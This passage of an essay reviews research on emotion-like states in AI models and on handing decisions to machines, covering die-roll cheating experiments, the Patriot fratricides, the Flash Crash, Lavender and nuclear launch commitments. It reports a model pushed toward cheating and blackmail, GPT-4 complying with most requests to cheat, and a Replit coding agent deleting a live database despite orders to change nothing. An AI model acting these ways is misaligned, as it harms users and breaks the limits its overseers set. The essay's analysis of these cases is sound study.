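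When asked how a single result would feel, however, most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated many results in one list, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The way a question presents outcomes can therefore change a model's ratings, although this is not the classic framing test, in which people see the same options described as gains or as losses. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' decisions better than the money did.

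A prompt can make a model extremely cautious. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, normally gambled when the expected value favoured it and showed little loss aversion. When a prompt told the model that it was even mildly afraid, it refused every gamble. Steering the model's internal activity toward fear had a smaller effect, and the model still gambled more as the odds improved, as frightened people do.

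The model may have refused the gamble because it was complying with the user. Tak and colleagues illustrate this with reasoning in which the model avoids the gamble because the user wants it to show fear. Compliance could also explain why the unnamed emotions in the Iowa experiment had so little effect, though the tasks and models differed too.

Models can also share human habits that don't depend on emotion. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six older models with people at rock-paper-scissors. An ideal player would be unpredictable, but the next move depended on the last result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. Against a simple program that kept its move after a loss and changed it in a fixed way after a win, people won about six more rounds than they lost. The models lost about six more than they won because they were slower to adapt.

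### Which machines the argument covers

The argument assumes that machines are free of emotion-like influences. That is true of a hand-written launch rule, a poker program or a trading algorithm, but not necessarily of a language model or a larger system that relies on one for advice. The more human writing a machine learns from, the less its maker can assume that it is free of human influences. Each model has to be tested separately, since anger made one model explore less and another explore more.

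Some of these influences resemble useful caution. The "afraid" representation became more active as a dose grew more dangerous, and the "nervous" one seems to have made blackmail less likely. Steering Qwen3-4B toward fear made it more careful without making it ignore the payoffs. But each finding comes from only one or two models, and none involved a military decision. The "desperate" representation had an effect more like human error, pushing the model toward the cheating and threats that people under pressure also resort to. GPT-5.2's late escalation in Payne's nuclear games looks similar, but nobody measured the model's internal activity, and the rules of the games could explain the escalation.

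Human caution may also last longer than these representations do. A president who is afraid of nuclear war on Monday will probably still be afraid on Thursday. Anthropic found that Claude's representations mostly follow what the model is writing at the moment, so they can switch to a character's emotions during a story and back afterwards. A designer who wants a machine to stay cautious throughout a crisis would do better to write its limits down as rules.

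Emotion representations may be more useful as an alarm. Anthropic suggests that developers watch for spikes in the "desperate" or panic representations, and warns that training a model to hide emotional language might only conceal the activity behind it. When Hollowell ran Gemma's representations over ordinary documents, 53 percent of them peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a minor word such as "the", though the surrounding passages usually fitted the emotion. A monitor would therefore have to judge whole passages, and in a fast-moving crisis someone would still need time to act on its warning.

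## Handing decisions to machines: experiments and systems in use

A commander who hands a decision to a machine still chooses its goal, how certain it must be before acting and whether it needs approval first. Through those choices, the commander's scruples can still influence what the machine does. But delegation can also weaken scruples, because the person giving the instructions no longer has to carry out the act. Experiments have found both effects.

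### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people privately roll a die ten times and report the results. Participants earned one US cent for each point they reported, so an honest player could expect about 35 cents in all, while one who always reported a six would get 60.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do so in one of three ways:

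| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Reported the rolls themselves** | About 95% |
| **Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2"** | About 75% |
| **Chose example data to train the machine** | About 50% |
| **Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"** | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same.

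Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial toward profit lets them leave the lying to the machine, without explicitly ordering a lie as they would by writing "if 2, report 6." This explains why honesty was so low with the dial, but not why it fell to 75 percent among people who had to spell out every false report, a drop the researchers had not expected.

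The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports an experiment in which people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. People did not clearly request more cheating from the model than from the human. But human agents obeyed only 42 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying earned them a bonus, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 percent. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed 26 percent and GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent.

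The people who wrote the die-roll instructions reported that about 15 percent of them asked for full cheating. Out of 100 instructions, human agents would therefore have cheated fully about 6 times and GPT-4 about 14. Moral restraint was lost because GPT-4 rarely refused to cheat, though the writers' intentions were the same.

### Programming a car in advance

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, got a more hopeful result. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes their first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each time their simulated car stopped, they could leave the air conditioning on for comfort or turn it off to save energy for everyone's benefit. Half decided at each stop, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed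 it were more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

Larger follow-ups, bringing the total to 1,225 people, found the same effect. It held whether the other players cooperated or competed, and even when people could change their minds at any time. Gratch had expected the opposite, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The team concluded that programming makes an immediate selfish reward less prominent. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four earlier studies in which people also made fairer decisions in ultimatum games and negotiations when an agent represented them.

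Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested 460 people in a game that more closely resembled a shared danger. Four players started with 40 coins each and had ten rounds to pay a total of 80 into a common fund. If they fell short, they had a 50 percent chance of losing what they had kept. Each player was certain to keep 20 coins if everyone paid a fair share, and could expect the same amount on average if nobody paid.

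People who programmed an agent contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, but their groups were worse at hitting the target. When players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, the groups of agents overshot the target, contributing about 92 coins on average. When players could pay any whole number of coins from 0 to 4, 91 percent of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, significantly more than the groups of agents. People playing for themselves could see the fund running short and pay more, while an agent could adjust only in ways its owner had foreseen.

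### Distance from the temptation and from the deed

The two sets of results are compatible if delegation can weaken both temptation and guilt. A driver who programs the air conditioning in advance is less tempted because they are not yet hot. Someone who turns a dial toward profit feels less guilt because they are less directly involved in the lie. Delegation should then improve behaviour when the main problem is temptation in the moment, and worsen it when people were held back mainly by reluctance to do the deed.

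The starting points also differed. Because 95 percent of people were honest when they reported for themselves, delegation had little room to make them more honest. The type of behavior differed too, since leaving the air conditioning on is selfish but not dishonest. An experiment would have to vary the timing and the vagueness of the instructions separately to show how much each matters.

If the explanation is right, officers who set precise limits on a weapon in peacetime may show more restraint than angry soldiers would in battle. But officers who give the weapon a broad goal, such as destroying as many enemy units as possible, may permit killings they would not order individually.

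### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down missiles in a nuclear war, when few friendly aircraft would be in the area.

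On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado began its descent toward a base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much too broad for Iraq.
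- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning its crew.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A little hesitation might therefore have saved the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed their procedures.

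Commanders then added a pause by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. In early April, radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for a missile, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

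Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was relying too heavily on the automatic mode. The Army had since cut operators' training and experience. In a 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence.

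The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board considered the largely automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for a war with 41,000 allied flights and nine such missiles. With 60 batteries, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce about three errors in three million observations. The board recommended giving operators more control.

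### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The US market regulators published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which traced the sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in a market already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
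2. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began selling them rapidly to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At 9 percent, a rise from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute would increase its sales from 900 to 2,700.
3. Other buyers withdrew. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, futures prices fell 1.7 percent.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

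High volume had been a poor guide for the fund's program, because the same contracts were passing back and forth and few new buyers had arrived. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned, but the program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices climbed. One episode can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing is strong evidence.

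The market for individual shares had no such common pause. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and some of the people who had to decide whether to restart them feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. As those firms withdrew, placeholders were the only bids and offers left for some orders, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. Each firm had good reason to be cautious, but their combined withdrawal left the market without buyers. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped sellers as well as buyers.

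People also helped cause the crash. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing large orders he intended to cancel. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed.

### Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had at one stage marked up to 37,000 men as suspected militants. The army had approved Lavender's use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding it about 90 percent accurate.

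One officer, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, told Abraham that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier grieving for a friend. He said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier.

His first remark resembles Arkin's argument that machines would not seek revenge. The second suggests that the machine's lack of emotion also made the person using it less reluctant. Officers described checks of about 20 seconds, often only to confirm that the target was a man. Such a check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a relative with a militant's name.

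People also decided how much harm was acceptable. Two of the officers said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Others said their superiors demanded more targets. Anger could have influenced those limits and demands even though software ranked the targets.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts independently examined each target under international law. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outsider has published records of how long the checks took. Even if the military's general description of its procedures is accurate, officers could have skipped them under pressure.

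In February 2025 the Associated Press reported a case in which a human check caught a machine's mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer found that a system had linked several people to a spreadsheet headed "finals" in Arabic, which was a list of about 1,000 students sitting exams. In some files, the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence. The officer noticed the mistake because he read the document instead of relying on the system's summary.

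### Building restraint in

Designers can forbid a machine to do certain things. Köbis and colleagues tried three messages on four language models: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. The prohibition worked best when it came at the end of the user's instructions. The general reminder did not stop most of the models from misreporting, so someone has to foresee the exact misdeed and forbid it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may respond differently.

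A written prohibition can also fail outright. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of anything like panic because models imitate human writing. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data even when an agent ignores its instructions, as long as the agent can't access the live database.

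But hard locks can also block necessary acts. After the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, ballistic missiles would often have arrived before the crews received permission to shoot. In Hawley's account, the rule did no harm because Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that needed stopping.

A confidence threshold stops a machine from acting when its confidence score is too low. It would not have saved the Tornado, which met all the computer's criteria for a missile. People can also lower a threshold when it blocks actions they want to take. Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked depended on where officers set the threshold, and that a looser definition of a militant led the system to include police and civil-defence workers.

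Forced pauses work only if people understand what ends them, as the F-18 case showed. They can also start a rush. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Traders apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. The rule shut the market early twice in its first four days, and the regulator suspended it.

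Human approval has a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong:

| | 20 seconds each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer's time** | 5.6 hours | 333 hours |
| **Wrong recommendations caught (assumed)** | 10 | 80 |
| **Wrong recommendations approved** | 90 | 20 |

The quick review removes only a tenth of the errors, although a person remains formally in charge. Removing most of them requires the slow review, which loses most of the machine's speed. Adding reviewers would save time, as long as each could still disagree with the machine.

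Approval becomes a formality because a reviewer who has seen the machine get hundreds of cases right has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and may have to justify a delay to superiors. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are so bad at sustained watching. An Army general described the Patriot crews' problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

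After 2003 the Army taught Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications and gave them practice cases based on the shootings, though Hawley still considered the training too short. Organisations can also test reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors. Airport security services do this by showing fake images of weapons on X-ray screens, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss.

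### Promises about nuclear launch

As of August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

In 2022, the United States made an unusually broad commitment to keep a person involved in every step critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Pranay Vaddi recalls that Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi was simpler and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi describes it as evidence that both countries have the same intention, not as an agreement.

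None of this keeps AI out of nuclear forces. Chris McGuire, another former official in the same discussion, wants AI used throughout early warning and detection, with the launch decision left to the president. The president could then have to decide in a few minutes, based on a warning that no person had time to examine. That might satisfy the shorter promise and still leave the president with little more control than the officers who checked Lavender's targets for 20 seconds.

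The promises also allow systems that most people would call automated. Perimeter passed launch authority to an official in a bunker, so Russia could keep such a system and still say that a human was in control. Secrecy would make the promises hard to check.

### Counting uneventful use

The error rate for the Patriot shootings varies widely depending on what one counts. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put them at 18 percent of engagements, or two out of 11. Across the 41,000 allied flights, they come to about one in 20,000. A commander can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a decision to fire, while the second gives a rough idea of the risk to a pilot on each flight. Neither figure shows whether crews firing manually would have shot down fewer aircraft or let more missiles through.

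Incident reports are much better for learning how a failure happened than how often such failures happen. The shooting down of one F-18 was enough to show that an order to prepare a launcher could cause it to fire. But investigators seldom write reports about days when nothing went wrong. Hawley heard stories of Patriot batteries nearly firing on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have counted these near misses.

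There is no reliable public count of the people Lavender wrongly marked, and no comparable figure for targets that officers chose without it. Researchers can say more about markets because exchanges record every order, on quiet days as well as bad ones.

Even a complete record of use without failures sets only a loose upper limit on the risk of failure. If a system has worked n times without failing, and each use is independent, its chance of failing could still be as high as about 3/n per use (at 95 percent confidence). The 147 NORAD conferences that ended without a mistaken launch are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 2 percent each time. The same limit would apply to a machine with the same record. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 alarms without a mistake, and nobody can collect that many real alarms for a nuclear launch system.
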